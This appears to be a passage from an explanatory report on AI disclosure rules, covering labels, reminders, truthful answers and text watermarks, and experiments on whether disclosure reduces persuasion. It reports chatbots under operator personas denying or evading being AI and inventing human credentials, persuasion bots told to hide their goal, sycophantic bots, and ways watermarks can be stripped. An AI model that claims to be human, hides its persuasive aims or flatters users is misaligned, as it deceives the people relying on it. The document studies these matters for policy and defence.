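Once a law obliges someone to give a notice, the notice still has to reach the listener. There are four main ways to deliver one:

- a label in the interface, such as "AI assistant" above a chat or a recorded announcement at the start of a call,
- a reminder that repeats the notice during the conversation,
- a truthful answer when the user asks,
- a machine-readable mark in the output.

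| | Label | Reminder | Truthful answer | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Whoever controls the interface | Whoever runs the conversation | The model's developer, and the user who asks | The developer, and whoever runs the check |
| When the listener learns | At the start, on noticing it | At set intervals | After asking | After a check, perhaps long after reading |
| If someone copies the text | The label stays behind | The reminder stays behind | The new reader has no AI to ask | A mark in the wording can survive |
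| On the telephone | Needs a spoken announcement | Interrupts the call | Works without a screen | Software must analyse the audio |
| How failure shows | An inspector can see that it is missing | Only in conversations long enough to need one | A tester can record the false answer | Nothing looks wrong to the reader |

### Labels, and whether people notice them

An AI label is easy to add and reaches people who would never think to ask, but whoever controls the interface can leave it out or make it hard to see. *Disclosure by Design* (2026), by Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reproduces the notices that the chatbots Claude and Character.AI displayed in January 2026, both in small type. The researchers suggest that the small type may be deliberate, since it technically meets a transparency requirement without disturbing users who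 want immersion.

On social networks, the person who posts usually decides whether to label AI content. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), the large platforms require users to declare realistic synthetic content. The platforms usually add a label themselves when someone has used the platform's own AI tools. A user who wants to deceive others can make the content with other tools and not declare it.

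Most people notice a label that an experimenter puts directly in front of them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasion experiment, 97.8% of the participants who saw an AI label before the chat remembered it at the end. Although 29.5% of those who saw no label also reported one, correcting for such false memories lowers the 97.8% figure by only about one point. The label added little, since 98% of the participants without one also knew they had talked to an AI. Fewer people, 79.1%, remembered the intent disclosure, which was the only notice that weakened the chatbot's effect.

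Some readers miss notices even when told to read them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked the eyes of 40 people on a research campus as they read news articles. Eight of each person's twelve articles had an AI notice at the top, which the researchers told participants to read first. Six of the 40 later reported that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six from the analysis, which is reasonable in a study of how notices affect people who read them, but a prediction of a law's effect based on such results also has to account for people who miss the notice.

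The remaining 34 readers looked longer and moved their eyes more often when the notice was a single line than when there was no notice or a detailed one. Prajod and colleagues think a short notice makes readers wonder what the AI did without telling them. The evidence for this is limited because the measurements covered the notice and article together, everyone read the articles without notices first, and only about 17 people saw each kind of notice. Still, the detailed notices of roughly 60 words did not measurably increase readers' effort, so a drafter need not assume a notice must be very short.

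A label's design matters as well as its length. In an experiment with pictures of faces, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that labels changed how people explored the picture. The study gives this as a reason to design the label and the picture together, though a label beside text may work differently. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) reports interviews with sighted and blind people about AI labels. Blind and low-vision participants often missed single-line labels, partly because the surrounding pages were hard to navigate with a screen reader. On Instagram's mobile app, the AI label alternated with other information in the same spot, and one participant wanted it to stay still.

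People may also stop noticing labels they see every day, as Gausen and colleagues warn, citing earlier research on browser security warnings and notifications. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with AI labels. Prajod and colleagues' experiment lasted about an hour, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had one short chat, so neither study can show what happens after months of exposure. A drafter who requires a uniform icon makes the label easier to learn but perhaps also easier to ignore, especially if it appears on content where the use of AI hardly matters.

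### Reminders during a conversation

A reminder gives people a second chance to notice, but the timing in current laws suits long companionship better than persuasion. New York's law on companion chatbots requires a notice every three hours, which would come long after the two to six turns in which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot changed people's views. A drafter worried about persuasion could instead require the reminder at specific moments, such as when the chatbot first recommends a purchase or discusses how to vote.

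Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders may also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their concern that the notices could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. They also doubt that reminders do much for users who knowingly chose to talk to a chatbot. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports a further worry that reminded users may reveal more intimate information, which lacks the legal protection it would have with a doctor or lawyer.

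These reasons for caution apply more to companion apps, where most users know they are talking to an AI, than to sales chatbots, which customers may mistake for employees. The two researchers do not reject reminders altogether. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

### Asking the AI: the AI Security Institute's study

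An AI system can truthfully answer someone who asks whether it is human without needing a screen, so this form of disclosure could work in a phone call or inside a messaging app. Utah's duty to disclose on request depends on such answers. Gausen and colleagues tested whether AI systems give them by asking six text models 20 versions of the question, including "Are you a human?" and "Am I talking to a computer program right now?". The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next and EVI, a system from the voice AI company Hume.

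Operators usually give a model written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. The researchers wrote 35 system prompts. Five described an ordinary helpful assistant, and the other 30 gave the model one of five human personas, with a short or long description and one of three levels of pressure to maintain it. Each of the 20 questions ran ten times with each system prompt, for a total of 7,000 text trials per model. GPT-4o, one of the six tested models, graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 198 of 200. Evasive answers, such as calling the question "kinda deep", counted as failures to disclose.

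The operator's instructions made an enormous difference:

| Operator's instructions | Share of text answers that disclosed the AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Near 100% for most models, much lower for EVI |
| A simple human persona | Under 50% for most models |
| A persona the model must not break | Lower still |
| A persona, with disclosure forbidden | Below 1.5% for every model |

The second row matters most for honest businesses. A company may give its chatbot a name and an age without intending to deceive anyone, but customers who ask whether it is human may still get a false or evasive answer. Longer persona descriptions generally lowered disclosure further. The last row matters for fraud because a dishonest operator could suppress disclosure with ordinary instructions and no technical skill.

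The researchers also tested GPT-4o and EVI by voice in 42,000 trials, using six synthetic voices to ask the questions. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while EVI showed no consistent pattern. Adding an instruction to disclose when asked raised the disclosure rate for these two systems in some conditions, but where the operator's other instructions forbade disclosure, the rate stayed below 25% and was often zero.

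Every trial was a single question in English, written by the researchers. Several of the models were also old by the time of the study, including GPT-4o (May 2024) and Llama 3.3 (December 2024).

### Newer models and real people's questions

*RealityTest* (June 2026), by the institute's researchers, addressed several of these limits. The researchers described ambiguous situations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. This produced 3,152 written and spoken test questions in five languages.

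Only 31% of the responses were direct questions about whether the other side was a machine. Another 18% were questions about personal matters, such as whether the other side was married, and 11% were requests for something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call. About 37% contained no clear attempt to find out, although some of these participants had misunderstood the task. Direct questions were least common in situations involving dating, financial scams and social media. *RealityTest* suggests that people on a dating site may not want to offend a real match.

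The main test used only the direct questions and gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service representative, without mentioning disclosure. The rates for 17 text models ranged from 8% to 92%:

| Model | Disclosure when asked directly, in text |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Grok 4 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 30% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |
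| Mistral Large | 8% |

Newer models therefore don't reliably disclose that they are AI either, though some do much better than GPT-4o. These models all predate June 2026, so the results may not hold for later ones.

Each model's disclosure rate also varied widely with the question and the situation. The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in text, compared with 18% for the choice of model. Across models, the estimated disclosure rate was 40% in customer service, 23% in financial scams and 17% in dating. Direct questions were both rarer and less effective in the situations where people had the most to lose.

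If only direct questions produced a disclosure, and 31% of users asked one, a model that answered 92% of them truthfully would disclose to about 29% of users. The real share could be higher because some indirect questions would also expose an AI, or lower because the participants in this study already knew that they were supposed to find out.

The researchers then tested the three best text models and the three best speech models under different instructions. The models disclosed in 75–91% of cases with no role and in 52–78% with one. When the operator's instructions forbade disclosure, the rate was 3–27%. Longer conversations sometimes raised disclosure and sometimes lowered it, so a truthful answer at the start does not guarantee one later. All four models tested in both forms disclosed slightly less in speech than in text, although the spoken and written questions differed. The earlier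 study found the opposite for GPT-4o.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) gave three commercial models human personas of the kind a romance scammer might use, and none ever disclosed that it was an AI when asked.

An operator can easily make a chatbot more likely to disclose that it is an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 openly available models how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three related questions, but never asked directly whether they were AI. The models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers with neutral instructions but in only 36% when given a professional persona. Some that played a neurosurgeon described a medical school and a surgical residency. Telling the neurosurgeon to answer honestly about its true nature raised disclosure from 23% to 67%, whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised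 it only to 26%. A regulator could therefore ask operators to include the specific instruction and to test the chatbot in the role it will play.

### Training truthful answers into the model

Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model itself, so that it doesn't depend on each operator's interface or instructions. Under their proposal, the model must say it is an AI whenever someone directly asks whether it is an AI or a human, even during role-play. It may otherwise stay in character. A companion could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is a question about its role, but not to "Are you human?".

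The researchers suggest methods that developers already use for other safety rules. Developers can include instructions that try to suppress disclosure in training and reward the model for still answering honestly about its identity, so that it learns that operators can choose its style but can't turn off disclosure. Filters can also detect questions about identity and replace evasive answers. The researchers considered a universal safe phrase that would always produce a disclosure, but rejected it because users would have to know the phrase and attackers would know which response to remove.

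The proposal would help honest operators whose personas suppress disclosure by accident, and it would make deception harder for anyone who rents a model from a company that enforces the rule. But operators could still remove this form of disclosure on their own, contrary to what Gausen and colleagues claim. Someone who downloads an openly available model can retrain it, and any operator can put a second program between the model and the user to replace the honest answer.

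As with Utah's law, the larger limit is that people who suspect nothing don't ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of scammers who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. They reply that scammers would still have to risk a victim asking or spend effort suppressing the answer, and that public campaigns could teach people to ask. Because some people still won't ask, there is reason to combine truthful answers with labels, which are meant for them.

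### Statistical watermarks in text

Labels and truthful answers both depend on the original conversation. A machine-readable mark can in principle follow the text elsewhere, but not every kind does, including data attached to a file that records which tool made it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that screenshotting an image removes this data, and that a platform may strip it when users share the file. Copying a paragraph also leaves the file's data behind.

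A statistical watermark is a pattern in the words themselves. Google's SynthID, for example, includes a watermark for text. A simple design works like this:

1. A language model writes one word (strictly, one word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary.
2. Watermarking software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and favours one half. The division looks random and changes from word to word.
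3. The software slightly raises the probability of the favoured words. The model can still choose another word where the favoured ones fit badly.
4. To check a text later, software with the same key recreates the divisions and counts the favoured words. It doesn't need to run the model.

A person who writes without the key will choose a favoured word about half the time. A 200-word text by that person would contain about 100 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average. A count that high would occur by chance in roughly one human-written text in 100 million, so it is strong evidence of the watermark.

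More generally, if a share f of n words is favoured, the count is (2f − 1)√n standard deviations above the average, so the evidence weakens as the text gets shorter. A 20-word comment with the same 70% share has 14 favoured words, only 1.8 standard deviations above the average of 10. About 6% of human-written comments of that length would have at least as many. Text that allows little choice of words, such as a quotation or an address, also has little room for a watermark.

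Rewriting weakens the signal too. Suppose someone replaces the second half of the 200-word text with their own words. The first half still has about 70 favoured words, and the new half has about 50 by chance, for a total of 120. About 0.3% of human-written texts of that length would reach that count, so a platform that used it as a threshold would wrongly flag about 3,000 in every million.

The position of the changes also matters because, in this design, each division depends on the previous word. Changing every other word would erase the signal, even though half the original words would remain. Translating the text into another language would erase it too.

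Watermarks have an advantage over detectors that judge unmarked text by its style, because a designer can calculate a watermark's false positive rate in advance. But a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. An operator may have used a model without a watermark, or one whose watermark key the checker doesn't have.

A watermark informs readers only if someone checks for it and shows them the result. A person who receives a suspicious email would have to find a tool that detects the right watermark and paste in enough of the text. A phone call leaves even less time to check, and Gausen and colleagues describe detecting synthetic speech in live audio as an open problem. A platform could check posts automatically and label them with the result, but users would still have to notice the label.

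## Testing whether informed listeners discount the message

People who have read and understood a bot disclosure may still believe the message as much as they would have without it. In most of the recent experiments, an AI changed people's views about as much when they were told it was an AI as when they weren't. Telling people what the AI was trying to achieve had a larger effect.

The results depend on what participants would have believed without the label. A label can correct a mistake about the source only if people are making one, so an experiment in which everyone already knows they are talking to an AI can't show how people react when they learn that a supposed human is an AI. The results also depend on whether people read a fixed text or hold a live conversation, and on what the researchers measure. Someone may rate an article as less accurate because of its label and still support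 the policy it argues for as much as they would have without the label.

### People who already know that it is an AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly divided their 1,500 British participants into three groups. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, which spoke for a campaign promoting that policy.

- The control group saw no notice.
- The identity group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it.
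- The intent group saw the same card with more information. It warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

Average support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group, 13.1 points in the identity group and 6.3 points in the intent group. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments.

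The identity disclosure made no visible difference, but 98% or 99% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, so there were almost no mistakes for it to correct. The experiment therefore tests the effect of labelling an AI that people recognise, not of revealing one that they mistake for a human.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar result with personal advice. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real dispute from their own life with a chatbot. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on what participants thought of the chatbot or on how right they felt in the dispute. Participants without the banner probably knew it was an AI anyway.

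### How to test for the absence of an effect

An ordinary statistical test can't establish that a label has no effect. It measures how surprising the data would be if the true effect were zero, and data from a small or noisy study will often be unsurprising even when there is a real effect. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test instead. Before collecting data, they decide how large an effect would have to be to matter. They then test whether the data rule out an effect that large in either direction.

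Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limit at 3.7 points. After adjusting for participants' starting views, they estimated that the identity disclosure changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests:

- Is the effect above −3.7? The estimate lies (0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23, or about 3.1, standard errors above that limit.
- Is the effect below +3.7? The estimate lies (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23, or about 3.0, standard errors below that limit.

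The result is significant at the 5% level if each distance exceeds about 1.64 standard errors, and both do. A quicker way to get the same answer is to check that the 90% confidence interval, here −2.0 to 2.1, lies entirely between the two limits.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the limit, which is 3.7 points. A cut that large would be 29% of the control group's shift, and a regulator might well consider it worthwhile. The interval supports a stricter claim, that the label reduced persuasion by no more than about 2 points, or roughly a sixth of the control group's shift.

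### Texts by an unknown author

A reader of an unsigned text usually has fewer clues about who wrote it than someone in a chat window. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had GPT-4o write the messages in June 2024, corrected the factual errors by hand and ran the experiment in July. They attributed the same message to an "expert AI model", to a human policy expert or to nobody.

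The messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the attribution made no significant difference to this shift. It also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Disbelief in the labels doesn't explain this, since 92.0% of the participants who saw one accepted it. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so many people did learn something from the AI label.

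The confidence intervals do not rule out a modest discount. Compared with no label, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. But only 39% of the unlabelled group mistook the author for a human. If the label had lowered persuasion by 4 points among those people and had no effect on the rest, the average would have fallen by about 1.6 points, still within that interval.

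Comparing the AI label with the human label avoids this dilution. The AI label lowered persuasion by 1.04 points, with an interval from a 2.89-point reduction to a 0.80-point increase. Among participants who believed the labels, the estimated reduction was 1.82 points, and the interval extended to a reduction of 3.74 points, more than a third of the average shift. Older participants were persuaded 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one. The study rules out a large discount in the whole sample, but not a moderate one among people who would otherwise have assumed the author was human.

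The label's wording may also have mattered. "Expert AI model" is a more flattering description than any law requires, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a plainer or more sceptical label might have a different effect.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer label and a better sample. Their participants were 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited at randomly chosen addresses, whereas most of these experiments recruit volunteers from online panels. In mid-2024, the participants read an article on universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as its author.

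The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. It also slightly reduced readers' interest in learning more about the policy, but had no detectable effect on their support for it. The result for support is hard to interpret because everyone read an article and nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so it isn't clear how much the article persuaded readers to begin with. Readers also saw the label only after reading the article.

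Half of the participants in the experiment first read a short explanation of generative AI. The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 for them, compared with 0.24 for the rest. Part of the penalty may therefore come from unfamiliarity and could fade as people get used to AI text. The label also lowered perceived accuracy about equally whether the article presented both sides or only the advantages. If readers had used the label to think about the source's motives, it should have lowered perceived accuracy more for the one-sided article.

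Labels can also affect true and false texts differently. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment from the *Journal of Science Communication* in which 433 people rated posts about subjects such as food safety and heart health. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, some accurate and others modelled on common rumours. A label warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" made the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible.

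The researchers suggest that people treat machines as objective, a mental shortcut known as the machine heuristic. That alone would make true posts more credible too, so they also suggest that people want a human expert for explanations that need nuance. This account is speculative, and the posts imitated those on one Chinese platform. Gallegos and colleagues used factually correct messages and found no such loss of perceived accuracy.

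Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy such as an appeal to tradition. Participants rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on a five-point scale when they thought a human had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 when they had no information about the author. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label.

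In this experiment, an AI label made little difference compared with no label, but a large difference compared with believing that a human wrote the comments. People who thought they were reading human comments also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically. However, participants were asked to rate the logic of the comments, and the study did not measure whether the comments changed their minds.

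### Conversations with a supposed human

Researchers can imitate a concealed AI by telling some participants the truth about a chatbot and telling others that it is human.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or other ill-founded belief they held. Half of the participants thought they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". After two rounds, confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups.

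The comparison is imperfect because Boissin and colleagues never explicitly called the expert human. In comments at the end, 45% of participants in the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI and the others wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, compared with 42.7%). The result held when the researchers excluded those who had suspected an AI, and when they assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

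The data also favoured a model without the labels by more than 500,000 to 1. But the rejected model included the chatbot's tone and several interaction terms as well as the label. The figure is evidence against all of these together, so it overstates the case against an effect of the label alone.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, repeated the test with COVID-19 conspiracy theories and got a different result. They expected people to be more open to an AI than to a human. Participants who knew they were debating a chatbot became 7.1 points less confident in the theory. Those who thought they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker became about 13 points less confident, although the same chatbot wrote the replies under the same instructions. Confidence barely changed in a control group.

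This is the strongest recent evidence that people discount an AI in conversation, but it has an important weakness. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-partner group. Such people may be more sceptical in general, and there was no matching exclusion from the AI group. The excluded participants resembled the others in age, education and initial belief. They differed in gender, but controlling for gender did not remove the effect.

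Ballot and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference from Boissin's study. People may distrust AI more on health than on other subjects, and attitudes to chatbots may have worsened between the two studies. Their human label was also more explicit, so more of their participants probably had a false belief for the AI label to correct.

An older field trial found that disclosure had a much larger effect on what people did. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines versus Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, years before chatbots based on large language models were common. Each customer got a highly structured call from a chatbot or a human worker. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

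This drop doesn't measure how much less customers believed, because a customer who dislikes talking to machines can turn down the offer or end the call without weighing anything the machine says. Participants in the chat experiments had to complete the conversation to finish the study, so those experiments would not detect this kind of protection. Customers also judged the disclosed chatbot to be less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and those with more experience of AI reacted less strongly. Far more people have now used AI, so the effect may be smaller today.

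### The results side by side

The table shows the effect of an identity disclosure in each experiment. The comparison is with no notice, unless the table names another label.

| Experiment | What people believed without the notice | Format | Outcome | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Nearly all knew it was an AI | Live chat | Policy support | No reduction beyond about 2 points |
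| Ibrahim and colleagues | Probably knew it was an AI | Live chat | Feeling of being right | None detected |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 39% human, 31% AI, the rest unsure | Text | Policy support | None detected |
| Wang and colleagues | Not measured | Text | Perceived accuracy | 0.16 lower on a 5-point scale |
| Wang and colleagues | Not measured | Text | Policy support | None detected |
| The Debrief's science posts | Not reported | Text | Credibility | Lower for true posts, higher for false ones |
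| Nahar and colleagues | A human, because of a label | Text | Perceived logic of fallacies | 0.82 lower on a 5-point scale |
| Boissin and colleagues | An expert, whom at least 45% took for human | Live chat | Confidence in a belief | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | A human | Live chat | Confidence in a belief | About 6 points less persuasion |
| Luo and colleagues | Presumably a human | Telephone | Purchases | More than 79.7% lower |

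The three largest effects come from experiments in which people would otherwise have believed, or presumably believed, that a human was speaking. The exception is Boissin and colleagues' study, where many participants may not have believed this. The pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in subject, year and outcome.

Older research is also mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI communicators were as effective as human ones at changing attitudes and behaviour, but less effective at changing people's stated intentions.

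Legislators worry most about an AI that people mistake for a human and that argues for whatever its operator wants. None of the recent chat experiments tests quite that case. In Boissin's and Ballot's experiments, the chatbots that participants took for humans were correcting false beliefs, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot was recognisably an AI.

### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

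An intent disclosure roughly halved the effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot. The adjusted difference from the identity group was 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the disclosure was estimated to reduce the chatbot's effect on all 60 policies.

The researchers explain this by persuasion knowledge, Friestad and Wright's 1990s term for what people know about others' attempts to influence them. On this theory, people resist a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them, not merely because they know who sent it. A notice therefore helps if it reveals a persuasive purpose they had missed.

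Several measurements fit this account. Participants in the intent group were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the identity disclosure did not raise this awareness. The intent group also argued back more, with 15.5% using a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in their messages, compared with 7.1% of the control group. They stayed in the chat slightly longer and were hardly angrier, so they seem to have resisted by thinking of objections. The order of events is uncertain because participants answered the questions about awareness and objections only after reporting their new opinions.

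About a fifth of the intent group did not recall the notice, and 1.4% of the identity group mistakenly recalled one. If the notice worked only on the 77.7% of people whose recall it changed, its effect on them was about 8.6 points (the overall effect of 6.66 points divided by 0.777). The 6.66 comes from a slightly different calculation of the same effect. Drafters could therefore make the notice somewhat more effective by requiring better presentation, but even the people whose recall it changed would still have been persuaded to some extent.

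A legally required notice might also work less well than the one in this experiment. Participants learned the chatbot's goal, its methods and that it had been told to hide the goal, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. Learning that the chatbot would hide its goal may have caused much of the suspicion. An operator who complies with an intent-disclosure law would have no such instruction to reveal. The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign's methods and support stronger penalties for the campaign, which gives operators another reason to avoid disclosure.

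In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a warning that the AI was politically biased. They used ChatGPT to try to persuade 2,144 Americans to give up a common economic misconception that each held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

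This warning reduced the correction by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and a milder version reduced it by 23%. A warning that mentioned bias without specifying a direction had significantly less effect than either. As in the British experiment, people who got the strongest warning wrote and argued more.

Even a general warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies that compared a short warning about AI persuasion with no warning. The second study also tested a warning that disclosed which side the model would take.

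Ibrahim and colleagues' results are less encouraging. The researchers instructed their chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as justified, which made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users. Some participants saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

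The evidence that the warnings had no influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. The 95% interval for the warnings' effect on how right people felt extended to a reduction of 0.19 with the shorter warning and 0.20 with the longer one, so the study doesn't rule out a small benefit of that size.

The result may be weaker than in the British experiment because participants there learned that their particular chatbot had instructions to move them towards a named position. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner mentioned only what a chatbot "may" do, and people tend to think such warnings apply to others. Flattery may also work through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Neither banner made participants feel any less understood or validated.

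### Why identity disclosures often change so little

Boissin and colleagues think that people judge the facts and not the speaker, and a comparison with pictures supports this. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A realistic picture is evidence because a camera seems to have recorded the event, so learning that an AI made it removes that evidence. But a statistic in a text can still be true after the reader learns that an AI wrote it.

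*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, also describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which corrections of health misinformation were less persuasive when labeled "AI-written". Strong arguments partly offset this effect.

People can't be judging only the facts, though. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had the same instructions and kind of evidence in all three groups, but it lost half its influence when people knew its purpose. People also don't always notice when the facts are bad. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

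Another explanation is that people learned nothing new from the label. This is convincing for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, nearly all of whom already knew they were talking to an AI, but it can't fully explain Gallegos and colleagues' result, because fewer than a third of their unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message.

The remaining possibility is that people know the source is an AI but don't think of an AI as having a motive. Most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political leanings, and persuasion fell once the researchers supplied one. Ballot and colleagues' findings also fit, even though their participants rated the partner they knew to be an AI as less neutral than the supposed human. This difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. Participants gave the ratings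 after the debate, so some may have judged the chatbot biased because it had failed to convince them.

The explanation about motives covers more of the experiments than any other, though none covers them all. People discount an AI's message when they suspect the AI of taking sides, and the word "AI" alone doesn't always make them suspect that, so disclosing identity works in some settings and not others. Motives don't explain the results of Luo and colleagues' sales calls, since customers know that human salespeople want to sell things too. Those customers seem to have doubted the machine's competence.

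### When a failure to discount is a mistake

Giving an AI's message full weight isn't necessarily an error, because sound evidence is equally strong whoever presents it. Boissin and colleagues' participants were right to give up ill-founded beliefs when they heard good evidence against them, and an AI label that stopped them from doing so would not have been an improvement.

In two of the other experiments, discounting the message helped preserve false beliefs. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew they were debating a chatbot kept more of their confidence in a conspiracy theory than those who were deceived about this. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants with the firmest misconceptions, 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning reversed their view, compared with 34.4% of the control group. Luo and colleagues likewise thought that customers underrated a competent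 sales bot.

Gallegos and colleagues removed factual errors from the messages, so readers who accepted the stated facts were not misled by them. But the messages argued for one side, while the labels described them only as "information". A reader who mistook one for a balanced summary should have been more cautious, whether an AI or a human advocate wrote it, so accurately disclosing who wrote it does not correct that mistake.

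Full trust is harder to defend when the listener can't check the claims and the AI's instructions favor persuasion over accuracy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that study, automated fact-checking rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others. The typical conversation in the British experiment contained seven checkable claims, far more than most people would look up during a chat. Someone who knew the chatbot's purpose therefore had good reason to believe less of what it claimed. But the intent group's remaining shift of 6.3 points wasn't necessarily an error, since some of the evidence was presumably sound.

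Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study made the clearest mistake. The chatbot would have sided with users whatever they had done, so its approval was no evidence that they were right. People who had read the warning trusted the chatbot less, yet its approval apparently made them feel almost as justified as people who had not read it.

A useful notice would make people more sceptical of bad claims without making them doubt good ones. Few experiments vary both the message's quality and its label, and the results of the two that do conflict. Readers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment judged fallacies more harshly when they believed an AI rather than a human had written them, but judged sound comments equally fairly in both cases. With the Chinese-style science posts, the label raised trust in the false ones and lowered it in the true ones, so readers who followed it became worse at telling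 them apart.

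## What labels do to the messages that carry none

A disclosure law also affects messages without a notice. People who expect AI messages to carry a label may assume a person wrote an unlabelled message and trust it more. This gain in credibility is called the implied authenticity effect. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the same worry about edited media, calling it an "implied un-manipulated effect".

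Some of the credibility that unlabelled messages gain is justified, because if most AI persuaders label their messages, a larger share of the unlabelled ones come from honest people. But operators who conceal their use of AI gain credibility too.

### The arithmetic of partial compliance

In the first section's worked example, an honest human's assertion should move a listener's belief in a claim from 0.5 to 0.8, and an AI persuader's should leave it at 0.5. Suppose there are 500 honest humans and 500 AI persuaders. The listener knows these numbers and how many persuaders disclose, and ignores every labelled message.

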